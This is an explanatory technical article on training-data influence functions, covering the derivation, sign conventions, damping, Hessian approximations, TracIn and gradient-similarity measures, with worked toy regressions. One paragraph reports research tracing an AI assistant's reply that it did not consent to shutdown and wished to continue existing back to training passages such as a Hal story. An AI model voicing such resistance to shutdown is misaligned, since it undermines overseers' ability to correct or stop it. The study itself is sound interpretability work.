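# What Makes Training-Data Influence Scores Large: Gradient Similarity and Representativeness

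## What an influence score estimates

An influence score estimates how much a machine-learning model's error on one test example would change if one training example were removed and the model retrained. The training example might be a labelled photograph, a patient's record or a paragraph of text. The test example is any case where one wants to understand the model's behaviour. Researchers use the scores to trace an output back to the data behind it, to find wrongly labelled examples, and to work out why a model fails on some kind of input. This work is called data attribution. In their survey of the field, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call a training example a proponent if it improves the result on a test example and an opponent if it worsens it. Many other papers use the terms "helpful" and "harmful".

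The formula behind most of these scores, the influence function, is older than modern machine learning. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied the first derivative of a statistical estimator, which measures how fast an estimate changes when the data change slightly. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) also credits Jaeckel (1972) with a similar idea, the infinitesimal jackknife. Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982) is the standard reference for regression. Statisticians of that period worked with very small datasets, sometimes a couple of dozen examples. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the method to image classifiers and other machine-learning models. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*,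 applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss measures how badly the model does on one example, and training aims to minimize the total loss over all training examples.

A simple example is a model with one parameter, θ, that predicts θ for every input. The loss on an example with true value y is half the squared error, ½(θ − y)², and the training values are 2, 3, 4 and 7. The total loss is a parabola in θ with its minimum at the mean of the four values, θ = 4.

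The gradient of an example is the slope of its loss, here θ − y. At θ = 4 the four gradients are 2, 1, 0 and −3. The gradient for the value 7 is −3, so a slightly larger θ would lower the loss on that example. The four gradients add up to zero because θ = 4 minimizes the total loss.

The Hessian is the second derivative of the total loss, which measures how quickly the slope changes with θ. Here each of the four examples contributes 1, so the Hessian is 4. The larger the Hessian, the narrower the bowl formed by the loss curve, and the more the loss rises for a given small move away from the minimum.

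With many parameters, the gradient becomes a list of slopes, one per parameter, so it has a direction as well as a length. The Hessian becomes a square matrix that records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its number of entries is the square of the number of parameters, so a simple handwritten-digit classifier that Koh and Liang studied, with 7,840 parameters, has a Hessian with more than 61 million entries.

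### The leave-one-out question

Removing the value 7 from the training set and refitting the model lowers the mean from 4 to 3. On a test example whose true value is 6, the loss rises from 2 to 4.5. The difference, +2.5, is the leave-one-out effect, the change in test loss measured by retraining without the example. The positive sign means that the 7 helped on this test example.

This measurement takes one training run for every training example, which is trivial for four numbers. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) scored five million sentences as possible sources of a language model's grammar. Measuring the leave-one-out effect of each sentence would have required training five million models, though each would have been small by current standards. The influence function replaces those runs with a calculation on the one model already trained.

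### The derivation

Write L(z, θ) for the loss on example z, and $\hat\theta$ for the parameters that minimise the total loss over the training examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$. The trick is to turn removal, which is all or nothing, into something gradual. Give the training example of interest, $z_{\text{train}}$, a weight of 1 − t, so that t = 0 leaves it fully in the dataset and t = 1 takes it out. For each t there is a best set of parameters:

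$$\theta(t) = \arg\min_\theta \left[ \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta) - t\, L(z_{\text{train}}, \theta) \right]$$

At a minimum the slopes cancel. Whatever the value of t, then,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla L(z_i, \theta(t)) - t\, \nabla L(z_{\text{train}}, \theta(t)) = 0$$

where ∇L stands for the gradient. This condition holds for every t, so its derivative with respect to t is also zero. Differentiating at t = 0 gives

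$$H\, \theta'(0) - g_{\text{train}} = 0, \qquad H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla^2 L(z_i, \hat\theta)$$

with $g_{\text{train}}$ for the gradient of the training example at $\hat\theta$. (The product rule yields one more term, but it carries a factor of t and vanishes at t = 0.) Solving for θ′(0) gives the rate at which the parameters begin to move as the example fades out, $H^{-1} g_{\text{train}}$. If the parameters went on moving at that rate until t = 1, the whole change would be

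$$\hat\theta_{\text{without}} - \hat\theta \approx H^{-1} g_{\text{train}}$$

In the one-parameter case, this is the slope divided by the curvature, −3 / 4 = −0.75. Before the removal, the removed example's slope offset the sum of the other examples' slopes. Without it, the remaining slopes don't sum to zero, so the parameters shift until they do. How far they shift depends on how quickly the slopes change with the parameters, which the Hessian measures. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the other training points' "resistance" to the removal.

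The last step goes from parameters to test loss. For a small shift, the change in test loss is the shift multiplied by the slope of the test loss, summed over all parameters:

$$\text{influence score} = g_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_{\text{train}}$$

For the test value 6 the gradient is 4 − 6 = −2, and the score is (−2)(−0.75) = 1.5.

Computing $H^{-1} g_{\text{test}}$ first saves computation, because it only has to be done once for a given test example. Each training example then needs only its own gradient and a dot product (the two lists multiplied entry by entry, then summed). The inverse is the hard part. For large models nobody forms the full Hessian, and researchers approximate it instead.

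### Signs and scaling

From here on, a positive score means that removing the training example raises the test loss, so the example was helpful, and H is the sum of the second derivatives over the training examples. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) use the same convention in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, but much of the literature uses a different sign or scale. They point out that statisticians usually define influence as the effect of adding weight to an example, which reverses the sign. Many papers also average the Hessian over the n training examples, which makes its inverse n times larger, and only some of them put a factor of 1/n in front of the formula. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) follows Koh and Liang, so a positive value marks a harmful example. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020)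 keeps the averaged Hessian but reverses the sign, so a positive value marks a helpful one. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues, 2021) also averages the Hessian but includes the 1/n, which makes its formula equivalent to the summed version.

| Source | A positive value marks | Hessian in the formula | Multiply by this to get the score used here |
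|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | a harmful example | average | −1/n |
| Zhu and Cangelosi | a harmful example | average | −1/n |
| Barshan and colleagues | a helpful example | average | 1/n |
| Dawid and colleagues | a helpful example | average, with 1/n in front | 1 |
| Koh and colleagues | a helpful example | sum | 1 |

For a single model and dataset, the factor of n is the same for every training example, so leaving it out changes the size of the scores but not their ranking. Sindlinger and colleagues drop the factor and also rescale the curvature-corrected gradients to length one before multiplying them. The values they report are therefore cosines between −1 and 1 and no longer estimate a change in loss.

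### What the formula assumes

The derivation rests on three assumptions. The first is that training has reached a minimum and that it is the only one. If the slopes do not sum to zero at the final parameters, the condition that the derivation differentiates is false. If there are several minima, retraining could end up in a different one, and the formula would not account for that.

The second is that the loss has a second derivative and curves upwards in every direction. The eigenvalues of the Hessian are the loss's curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, and inverting the matrix means dividing by each of them. An eigenvalue of zero makes the division impossible, and a very small one makes the result very large. A negative one means that the parameters are not at a minimum. The usual repair is damping, which adds a constant to every eigenvalue to keep them all above zero. Damping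 also depends on the scaling convention, since a constant added to the averaged Hessian has the same effect as one n times larger added to the summed Hessian.

The third assumption is that the change is small. The formula takes the rate of change as the example's weight first starts to fall and extends it in a straight line to complete removal. This is a poor fit for the four-number dataset, where one example is a quarter of the data. The score is 1.5, but the true effect is 2.5. Part of the gap arises because the Hessian of 4 still includes the removed example. With the correct value of 3, the parameter moves by −1 and the estimate becomes 2. The remaining 0.5 comes from the curvature of the test loss, which a linear estimate ignores. If each of the four values occurs a hundred times and a single 7 is removed, the score is 0.015 and the true effect is about 0.0151. Koh and colleagues, for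 the same reason, expect the approximation to work for single examples in large datasets but doubt it when a large group is removed at once.

Neural networks usually violate the first two assumptions, as Sindlinger and colleagues and several others note. Retraining experiments can test how accurate the score remains when they do.

### Similar or merely unusual

The size of an influence score depends on the rest of the training set as well as on the training and test examples. In both versions of the toy dataset, the test gradient is −2 and the training gradient is −3. But the score is a hundred times smaller in the second version, because 99 other copies of the value 7 and 300 further examples limit how much one example can change θ.

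Dawid and colleagues, physicists who trained a neural network to recognise phases of matter, describe the value of an influence function as depending on how similar the test and training examples are and how representative they are of the dataset. Two examples are similar when their gradients, after a correction for curvature, point the same way, so that a parameter change that helps with one also helps with the other. This comparison does not directly involve pixels or words. Representativeness depends on where in parameter space the gradients point. Common examples tend to have gradients along steep directions, where the data constrain the parameters tightly and the inverse Hessian divides by a large number. An outlier's gradient may lie along a nearly flat direction that hardly any other example constrains, where dividing by a small number makes the score large.

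An influence score depends on factors besides gradient similarity, including gradient length. Examples that the model fits badly tend to have long gradients. Reading the score as gradient similarity is therefore a simplification, though a useful one if it holds up.

The distinction matters most to someone who receives a list of "the most influential training examples" as an explanation of what a model did. An example could rank high because it taught the model something relevant to the case at hand, or because it is so odd that removing it would change the model's behaviour on almost any input. Barshan and colleagues observed that the top examples are often outliers or mislabelled, and that the same few come up for many unrelated inputs. Such a list can help an engineer clean a dataset, but it doesn't really tell an end user why the model made a particular prediction.

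Sometimes, though, rare examples get high influence scores because they did cause the error. Koh and Liang trained a model on the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. Before training, they removed 20 children who had not been readmitted, leaving only four children, three of whom had been. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. When the researchers picked one of these errors at random and scored every training record, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next records.

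A language model's highest-scoring passages can share words with its output but have little to do with its meaning. Grosse and colleagues looked for the training text behind an AI assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down and would prefer to continue existing. They computed the scores on pretrained models, before any training as an assistant, and searched only part of the training text. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which a ship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages all shared short strings of words with the reply but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was a news report about a governing coalition that had lost its majority and so had "no right to continue existing".

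## Splitting a score into its factors

An influence score depends on gradient length, gradient direction and curvature, but we can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed. We can separate them using the Hessian's eigenvectors, the perpendicular directions whose curvatures are its eigenvalues. A step along one eigenvector changes the slope of the total loss only in that direction. We can therefore treat removing an example as a separate one-parameter problem along each eigenvector. The answer to each is slope divided by curvature, as in the four-number dataset.

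Write $v_j$ for the j-th eigenvector, scaled to length one, and $\lambda_j$ for the curvature along it. The component of a gradient g along that direction is $v_j^\top g$, and the score becomes

$$\text{influence score} = \sum_j \frac{(v_j^\top g_{\text{test}})\,(v_j^\top g_{\text{train}})}{\lambda_j}$$

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes this calculation as rotating both gradients into the eigenvectors' coordinates, then taking their dot product weighted by the inverse curvatures.

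The numerator sets the sign of each term. If the two gradients' components along a direction have the same sign, the term is positive, and removing the training example moves the parameters uphill on the test loss in that direction. Curvature is positive at a proper minimum, so it changes only the size of each term, but it can still flip the sign of the sum by giving some terms more weight than others. If either gradient has no component along a direction, the term is zero however flat the direction is.

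### A ten-point regression

As an example, a model with two parameters predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and its loss is half the squared error. It is trained on ten points. Eight common points lie at x = (1, 0), four with label 1 and four with label 0. Two rare points lie at x = (0, 1), one with each label. The common points involve only θ₁ and the rare points only θ₂, so least squares sets each parameter to the average label of its group, which gives a fit of (0.5, 0.5).

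Each point adds 1 to the curvature of its own parameter, so the Hessian is diag(8, 2) and its eigenvectors are the two parameter axes. Under this loss, an example's gradient is (prediction − label) × x. The test point is (1, 1) with label 1.5. The model predicts 1, so the test gradient is (−0.5, −0.5).

| Training point | Number of them | Gradient | Cosine with the test gradient | Influence score of each |
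|---|---|---|---|---|
| common, label 1 | 4 | (−0.5, 0) | 0.707 | 0.03125 |
| common, label 0 | 4 | (0.5, 0) | −0.707 | −0.03125 |
| rare, label 1 | 1 | (0, −0.5) | 0.707 | 0.125 |
| rare, label 0 | 1 | (0, 0.5) | −0.707 | −0.125 |

The cosine is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The common and the rare point with label 1 have the same cosine with the test point, and their gradients have the same length, 0.5. The rare point still scores four times as high. The scores differ only because of curvature, since the same product of components, 0.25, is divided by 2 for the rare point and by 8 for the common one. Removing one common point leaves seven others to determine θ₁, but removing one rare point leaves only one to determine θ₂.

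Switching a training point's label from 1 to 0 reverses its gradient, which reverses the sign of the score. The model's prediction for the test point is too low, and a training point with label 0 lowers it further.

The ten scores add up to zero, so negative scores offset any large positive score. This holds for any model at an exact minimum of its training loss, because the training gradients add up to zero there.

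The rare points score high only for some test points. If the test point moves to (1, 0) with label 1, its gradient becomes (−0.5, 0). The common points keep their scores of ±0.03125, but the rare points' scores drop to zero. An unusual example has a large effect on some direction in parameter space, but a given test example may not depend on that direction.

### Two lengths and a cosine

The same score also has a geometric form. Divide each gradient's component along $v_j$ by $\sqrt{\lambda_j}$, and call the result the corrected gradient, $\tilde g = H^{-1/2} g$. The influence score is then an ordinary dot product of two corrected gradients, which is the form that Sindlinger and colleagues start from. Any dot product equals the two lengths times the cosine of the angle between them:

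$$\text{influence score} = \lVert \tilde g_{\text{test}} \rVert \; \lVert \tilde g_{\text{train}} \rVert \; \cos(\tilde g_{\text{test}}, \tilde g_{\text{train}})$$

The test example's length is the same for every training example, so it scales all the scores for that test example equally and doesn't change their ranking. The training example's length does affect the ranking. The square of this length is $g_{\text{train}}^\top H^{-1} g_{\text{train}}$, the example's self-influence, which is its influence score on its own loss. Only the cosine can be negative, so its sign determines whether a training example counts as helpful or harmful. The cosine also lies between −1 and 1, so the score's magnitude can't exceed the product of the two lengths.

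| | Common point, label 1 | Rare point, label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient length | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Plain cosine | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Corrected gradient length | 0.177 | 0.354 |
| Corrected cosine | 0.447 | 0.894 |
| Influence score | 0.03125 | 0.125 |

Multiplying the corrected test gradient's length, 0.395, by the corrected length and cosine in either column gives that column's score. After the correction, length and cosine contribute equally to the fourfold gap between the scores. The rare point's gradient is twice as long as the common point's, and its cosine with the test gradient is twice as large.

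Rarity affects the cosine as well as the length. The plain test gradient lies at 45 degrees to both parameter axes. The correction divides its first component by √8 and its second by √2, which turns it towards the second axis, so it ends up 27 degrees from the rare point's gradient and 63 degrees from the common point's. Sindlinger and colleagues keep only the cosine, to stop outliers with very long gradients from dominating the scores. In the ten-point regression, this would halve the rare point's advantage.

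Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, compared the plain and corrected cosines on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They used ten sentences stating historical or scientific facts, such as who painted the Mona Lisa, and a paraphrase of each. The correction generally lowered the cosine between unrelated sentences, which made the paraphrases stand out more. They suggest this may be because steep directions carry what most text has in common, such as sentence structure, while flatter ones carry specific content.

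They compare this to TF-IDF, a weighting scheme from document search that gives a word less weight the more documents contain it. They prove that influence functions reduce to a version of TF-IDF for a very simple language model that ignores word order. For the larger model, the comparison is still a guess based on twenty sentences, and they did not examine what the individual directions encode.

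### How flat directions are handled

Neural networks have many eigenvalues close to zero, so researchers usually add a damping constant δ, which changes each denominator to $\lambda_j + \delta$. In the ten-point regression, δ = 2 changes the two positive scores to 0.025 and 0.0625, reducing the ratio between them from 4 to 2.5. At δ = 100 the larger score is only about 6 per cent higher, so how much the scores favour rarity depends partly on the researcher's choice of δ. *Steering by Influence* (2026) states that as damping grows, the score multiplied by the damping constant approaches the plain dot product of the two gradients, up to the choice of sign.

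Klochkov and Liu express this by weighting each direction by $\delta / (\lambda_j + \delta)$ relative to the plain dot product, where $\lambda_j$ is the curvature along that direction and $\delta$ is the damping constant. The weight is close to 0 when the curvature is much larger than the damping and close to 1 when it is much smaller. Directions with curvature far below the damping constant therefore all count about equally, and lying along an even flatter one barely raises an example's score.

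*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) treats damping as a soft way of discarding directions. In that view, projecting the gradients onto a small set of directions, which saves a lot of memory, is a hard way of doing the same. The scores depend heavily on which directions are kept. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) keeps those with the largest eigenvalues, partly because gradient updates tend to line up with them during training, though it also notes that influence grows along directions with small eigenvalues. In the ten-point regression, keeping only the steepest direction would leave the common points' scores unchanged but reduce the rare points' scores from the highest to zero.

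Even when every direction is kept, the eigenvalues have to be roughly right. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters on small networks trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits. In each setting, they retrained about 5,000 times on random halves of the training data and checked how well influence scores predicted the results. Closer approximations of the Hessian gave better predictions.

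One of their comparisons isolates the effect of the eigenvalues. K-FAC, a common approximation, builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but re-estimates the eigenvalues. Going from EK-FAC to K-FAC therefore changes only the eigenvalues, which the formula divides by. Across the settings, this step accounted for 35 to 70 per cent of the total approximation error and 18 to 46 per cent of the loss in predictive quality.

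It is unclear whether this carries over to larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues tried the eigenvalue correction on their language models, saw no clear improvement and went back to K-FAC. Instead of damping, Hong and colleagues dropped every direction whose curvature was below 0.0001 in absolute value. They did not check how much their results depend on that cut-off, which removes the directions where an atypical example could score highest.

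### Dropping one factor at a time

A gradient is itself the product of an error and a sensitivity. The error is how far the model's output is from the value that would minimize the loss, and the sensitivity is how much the output changes as each parameter changes. In the ten-point regression, the error is the prediction minus the label, and the sensitivity is x.

Under the loss that most classifiers use, the error shrinks towards zero as the model grows confident in the right answer. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) uses this to show that the gradients of a group of confidently classified examples can keep a high cosine with a direction in parameter space while shrinking to almost nothing, so the examples have almost no effect.

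Koh and Liang tested what happens when one leaves parts of the formula out. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With labels y of +1 and −1, the influence score for this model is

$$y_{\text{test}}\, y_{\text{train}} \; q_{\text{test}}\, q_{\text{train}} \; x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} x_{\text{train}}$$

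where x lists an image's pixel values and q is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Koh and Liang call $q_{\text{train}}$ the training-loss term. An image on which the model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.5 has fifty times the q of one on which it gives 0.01. The Hessian changes too. An image contributes to it in proportion to q(1 − q), so one that the model classifies confidently adds almost nothing to the curvature. In a least-squares regression every point at the same place holds the parameters equally firmly, but here the uncertain cases do most of the holding.

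Koh and Liang took an arbitrary test image of a 7 and plotted the full score of every training image against versions of the score with some factors left out. Without the training-loss term, many images whose full score was close to zero got large scores. The model already classified these images well, so removing them from the training set would barely have changed its parameters, however much they resembled the test image.

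Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 came out as helpful and every image of a 1 as harmful. This happens because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images cannot be negative either, and the labels alone determine the sign. In the full score, many of the harmful images were 7s. With both terms missing, the score was essentially the similarity of the raw pixels, and it tracked the full score poorly.

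A smaller example shows how curvature can make a 7 harmful to another 7. Images in this example have just two pixels, which usually light up together. The curvature is 9 along the direction in which both brighten, and 1 along the direction in which one brightens as the other darkens. Two images with the same label have pixel values (3, 1) and (1, 3). Their plain dot product is 6, made up of 8 from the shared direction and −2 from the contrasting one. After division by the curvatures, it is 8/9 − 2, or about −1.1. The result is negative because the division shrinks the images' similarity along the common direction ninefold but leaves their difference along the rarer direction unchanged.

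Koh and Liang found the same pattern with other test images. They compared the full formula with cut-down versions of it, which shows which parts of the formula matter. In a separate experiment, they tested whether the full formula predicts the effect of retraining. Their model is linear, so x stays fixed during training, whereas in a neural network the sensitivities change as the parameters do.

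### Global importance times similarity

Several other methods score training examples, and most of them also multiply some kind of weight by some kind of similarity. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, asked whether a score has to take this form. They write φ(i → x) for the contribution of training example i to the model's output at a test input x. They prove that φ satisfies five axioms exactly when

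$$\phi(i \to x) = \alpha_i \, K(x_i, x)$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is a global importance that belongs to the training example alone, whatever the test input. K is a kernel, a symmetric measure of similarity that behaves like a dot product. The axioms are:

- Self-explanation: if an example has no effect on the output at its own input, it has no effect anywhere.
- Symmetric zero: take two examples that each have some effect on themselves. If one has no effect on the other, the reverse also holds.
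- Symmetric cycle: go round any loop of training examples and multiply the scores along the way. The product is the same in both directions.
- Continuity: a tiny change to the test input makes only a tiny change to the score.
- Irreducibility: take any set of training examples and put their scores on one another in a square table. The determinant of that table is never negative.

The proof relies mainly on the cycle axiom. Given a fixed reference example, every other example's importance is its effect on the reference divided by the reference's effect on it. If the two have no direct effect on each other, the importance is the product of such ratios along a chain of examples that links them. The axiom guarantees that every chain gives the same value. Dividing each score by the importance of its training example gives a quantity that is the same in both directions, and continuity and irreducibility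 make it a proper kernel.

Influence functions have this form. The global importance is the error with its sign reversed, and the kernel is the dot product of the two sensitivities with the inverse Hessian in between. Representer point selection, an older method that works with a network's last layer, also has this form. It measures similarity between that layer's inputs. TracIn fits only loosely because it adds up gradient products from several checkpoints saved during training. Each checkpoint has its own errors and kernel, so the total may not reduce to one importance times one similarity. Tsai and colleagues treat TracIn as an extension with several kernels.

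This split differs from the one Dawid and colleagues describe, in which one factor is how unrepresentative an example is and the other is how similar it is to the test case. In the ten-point regression, the common and the rare point with label 1 both have a global importance of 0.5, because the model underpredicts both by the same amount. The kernel is 1/8 for the common point and 1/2 for the rare one. The difference in rarity therefore appears only in the kernel, the factor called similarity, while global importance measures only how badly the model fits the example.

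The axioms are also less compelling than they look in the theorem. Self-explanation is reasonable enough, but Tsai and colleagues say that continuity and irreducibility serve mainly to give K the properties of a kernel. The cycle axiom comes close to assuming the conclusion. It allows two examples to affect each other unequally only if a fixed weight on each example accounts for the difference, and retraining a neural network does not guarantee that. The most intuitive requirement, which Tsai and colleagues call efficiency, is that the contributions of all training examples add up to the model's output. It is not among the five axioms, and a score of this form can meet it exactly only if some weighted sum of the kernels reproduces the model.

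Influence functions can also violate the irreducibility axiom, which, for a single training example, requires the example's score on itself to be zero or more. In the ten-point regression, a common point with label 0 has a global importance of −0.5 and a kernel value with itself of 1/8, so its score on itself is −0.0625. This violation disappears if the score measures the effect on loss, because self-influence is then never negative. But the whole influence score is then already a kernel between labelled examples, so every global importance equals 1 and the theorem no longer splits the score into separate factors.

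The split is more useful for designing experiments, since researchers can change one factor and hold the other fixed. Tsai and colleagues trained small networks on two-class versions of four datasets. For each scoring method, they removed the examples it rated most harmful to a test prediction, up to a tenth of the training data, then retrained and measured how much the prediction improved. A larger improvement means the method was better at finding harmful examples.

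With the kernel fixed, the choice of global importance made a clear difference. Errors taken from the finished model gave 2.41 on MNIST and 2.81 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Errors summed over training gave 3.52 and 3.26. Removing random examples gave −0.50 and 0.14. Tsai and colleagues say this is probably because the loss flattens out by the end of training, so the final errors carry little information. An example that strongly affected the model early in training can have almost no error by the end.

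With the importance fixed, adding the inverse Hessian to the kernel improved results on images only slightly, from 3.52 to 3.66 and from 3.26 to 3.46, and both gains are within the margins of error. TracIn, which does not fit the theorem's form, had the highest average on MNIST, 4.20, but its margin of error overlaps with that of the next best method.

The kernel with the inverse Hessian did badly on the two text datasets, scoring 0.42 on toxic comments and 0.92 on news articles. Tsai and colleagues suggest this may be because they applied it only to the last layer, to save computation. But the last-layer kernel without the inverse Hessian scored 1.34 and 2.14, so the curvature correction, or the rough estimate of the inverse Hessian used for it, probably caused part of the poor performance.

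## Measuring the similarity of two examples' gradients

Researchers compare gradients in several ways, and the choice affects which training examples rank highest. The influence score is one such comparison. Methods that need less computation leave out the inverse Hessian, the lengths of the gradients or most of the network.

### The dot product and the cosine

The simplest measure is the plain dot product of the two gradients. It predicts what a single step of training does. Gradient descent, the standard way of training a network, moves the parameters a small distance against the gradient. A step of size η on one training example changes the parameters by $-\eta\, g_{\text{train}}$, so the test loss changes by about

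$$-\eta\; g_{\text{test}}^{\top} g_{\text{train}}$$

A positive dot product means that training on the example lowers the test loss, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. The sign of the dot product matches the sign of the influence score.

In the ten-point regression, the dot product with the test gradient is 0.25 for both the common and the rare point with label 1, whereas the influence score is larger for the rare point. A step of size 0.1 on either point raises the test prediction from 1 to 1.05 and lowers the test loss by 0.024, close to the 0.025 that the formula gives.

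The cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, which leaves only their directions:

$$\cos(g_{\text{test}}, g_{\text{train}}) = \frac{g_{\text{test}}^{\top} g_{\text{train}}}{\lVert g_{\text{test}} \rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{train}} \rVert}$$

Besides limiting the influence of outliers, the cosine corrects for the length of a text. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi et al., 2024), which presents a method for selecting a language model's training data, averages the loss over an answer's tokens (words or pieces of words). The answer's gradient is then the average of its token gradients, which tends to be smaller when there are more tokens. The dot product therefore favours short answers, and models trained on data selected with it did markedly worse.

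But the length of a gradient can also be informative. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*, found that mislabelled examples tend to have long gradients, so the cosine, which ignores length, discards information about which labels are wrong. They suggest normalising only the gradient of the clean example used for comparison.

The one-step derivation also gives no reason to divide by the gradients' lengths, as the cosine does. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which finished models were trained further, with and without individual examples, and the results were averaged over 100 random orderings of the data. The dot product generally predicted the resulting differences better than the cosine did, except on one set of photographs.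 Its predictions got worse as the extra training went on. The predictions from curvature-corrected scores worsened less, but they were never as good as the dot product's best.

### Adding up over the training run

Both measures use the gradients at one set of parameters, usually the final ones. By the end of training, the model may fit an example so well that its gradient has almost vanished. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposed TracIn, which follows the whole training run instead. The ideal form of TracIn scores a training example by adding up how much the test loss falls at each step that uses it. If each step uses a single example, the scores of all the training examples add up to the total fall in test loss. Influence scores, by contrast, add up to zero at an exact minimum.

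The ideal version is impractical because one would need to choose the test examples before training. Pruthi and colleagues therefore replace each fall with the step size times a dot product, and compute it only at saved checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn} = \sum_{k} \eta_k \; g_{\text{test}}(\theta_k)^{\top} g_{\text{train}}(\theta_k)$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the k-th checkpoint and $\eta_k$ is the step size used just before it. The formula assumes that steps are small and that, between consecutive checkpoints, the step size stays constant and training uses each example once. It does not require a Hessian or a model trained to a minimum of the loss.

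On a small digit classifier, the first approximation worked well, with a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss at individual steps. The choice of checkpoints mattered more, and a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step calculation than the last checkpoint did. On CIFAR-10, Pruthi and colleagues also looked for wrong labels by scoring each training example's influence on itself. They found more mislabelled deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more mislabelled trucks with a later one, probably because the network learned the classes at different times.

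The ten-point regression shows that a sum that includes early checkpoints also gives some extra weight to rarity, without using any curvature. If training starts at θ = (0, 0) and takes one step of size 0.1 on all ten points together, the eight common points move θ₁ to 0.4, while the two rare ones move θ₂ only to 0.1. After this step, the dot product with the test gradient is 0.6 for the common point with label 1 and 0.9 for the rare one. The rare point's dot product is larger because the model has barely begun to fit the rare points, so its error on the one with label 1 is still large. By the end of training, both dot products have fallen to 0.25.

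According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the worst-case computation for the step-by-step version scales with the number of examples times the number of parameters times the number of steps. That version also depends on the order in which training visits the data, so it almost certainly gives two identical examples different scores, while the checkpoint version gives them the same score. Even a few checkpoints add a lot of computation, so researchers often use only the last one, as *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes. TracIn then reduces to the plain dot product of the two examples' gradients at the end of training, when gradients tend to be smallest.

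### Curvature and damping

The curvature-corrected product is the damped influence score:

$$g_{\text{test}}^{\top} (H + \delta I)^{-1} g_{\text{train}}$$

I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Methods of this kind differ mainly in how they make the Hessian manageable. Besides K-FAC and EK-FAC, they include TRAK, TrackStar and DataInf. TRAK projects gradients of the model's output onto random directions and uses the results to build a small substitute for the Hessian. Its full version also trains several models. According to *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026), TrackStar compresses each layer's gradient from two sides. DataInf inverts a simple matrix for each training example and averages the inverses, whereas the formula calls for the inverse of the average.

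Approximations that take less compute can lose almost all of the curvature correction. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, DataInf's scores typically had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the plain dot products, so DataInf behaved much like a method with no curvature correction.

Heavy damping has the same effect on an exact Hessian. Multiplying every score by δ leaves the ranking unchanged, and for δ larger than the largest eigenvalue,

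$$\delta\,(H + \delta I)^{-1} = \left(I + \tfrac{1}{\delta}H\right)^{-1} = I - \frac{H}{\delta} + \frac{H^2}{\delta^2} - \dots$$

As δ grows, every term after the first shrinks towards zero. The first term is the identity matrix, so the rescaled score approaches the plain dot product. In the ten-point regression at δ = 1,000, the rescaled scores are 0.2480 for the common point with label 1 and 0.2495 for the rare point with label 1, both close to the dot product of 0.25.

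This happens because damping acts as a penalty on moving the parameters. Removing a training example shifts them by the Δ that minimises

$$-g_{\text{train}}^{\top}\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top} H \Delta + \tfrac{\delta}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

Under a heavy penalty the parameters hardly move, and over such a short distance the loss is nearly linear, so its curvature makes almost no difference. Wei and colleagues suggest adjusting δ to move between the two kinds of score. The effect of a given δ depends on the eigenvalues. If δ is ten times the largest one, the correction lowers the weight of any direction by at most an eleventh, and the result is essentially gradient similarity. Readers therefore need the size of the eigenvalues as well as δ to judge how much correction took place.

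### Gradients from part of the network

For a model with seven billion parameters, each example's gradient is a list of seven billion numbers. Storing the gradients of 270,000 candidate examples would mean storing almost two quadrillion numbers. A common shortcut is to use only the last layer's gradient, which treats the earlier layers as fixed. Pruthi and colleagues did this for their CIFAR-10 network.

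Another shortcut uses adapters, small sets of extra parameters trained while the original model stays unchanged. Xia and colleagues used LoRA, the most common kind, to select data for instruction tuning, the stage that trains a language model on requests and suitable answers. They first trained adapters on a random 5 per cent of a pool of 270,000 examples, saving four checkpoints. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the adapter gradient is less than 2 per cent of the model's size. They then compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers using random projection, which roughly preserves dot products.

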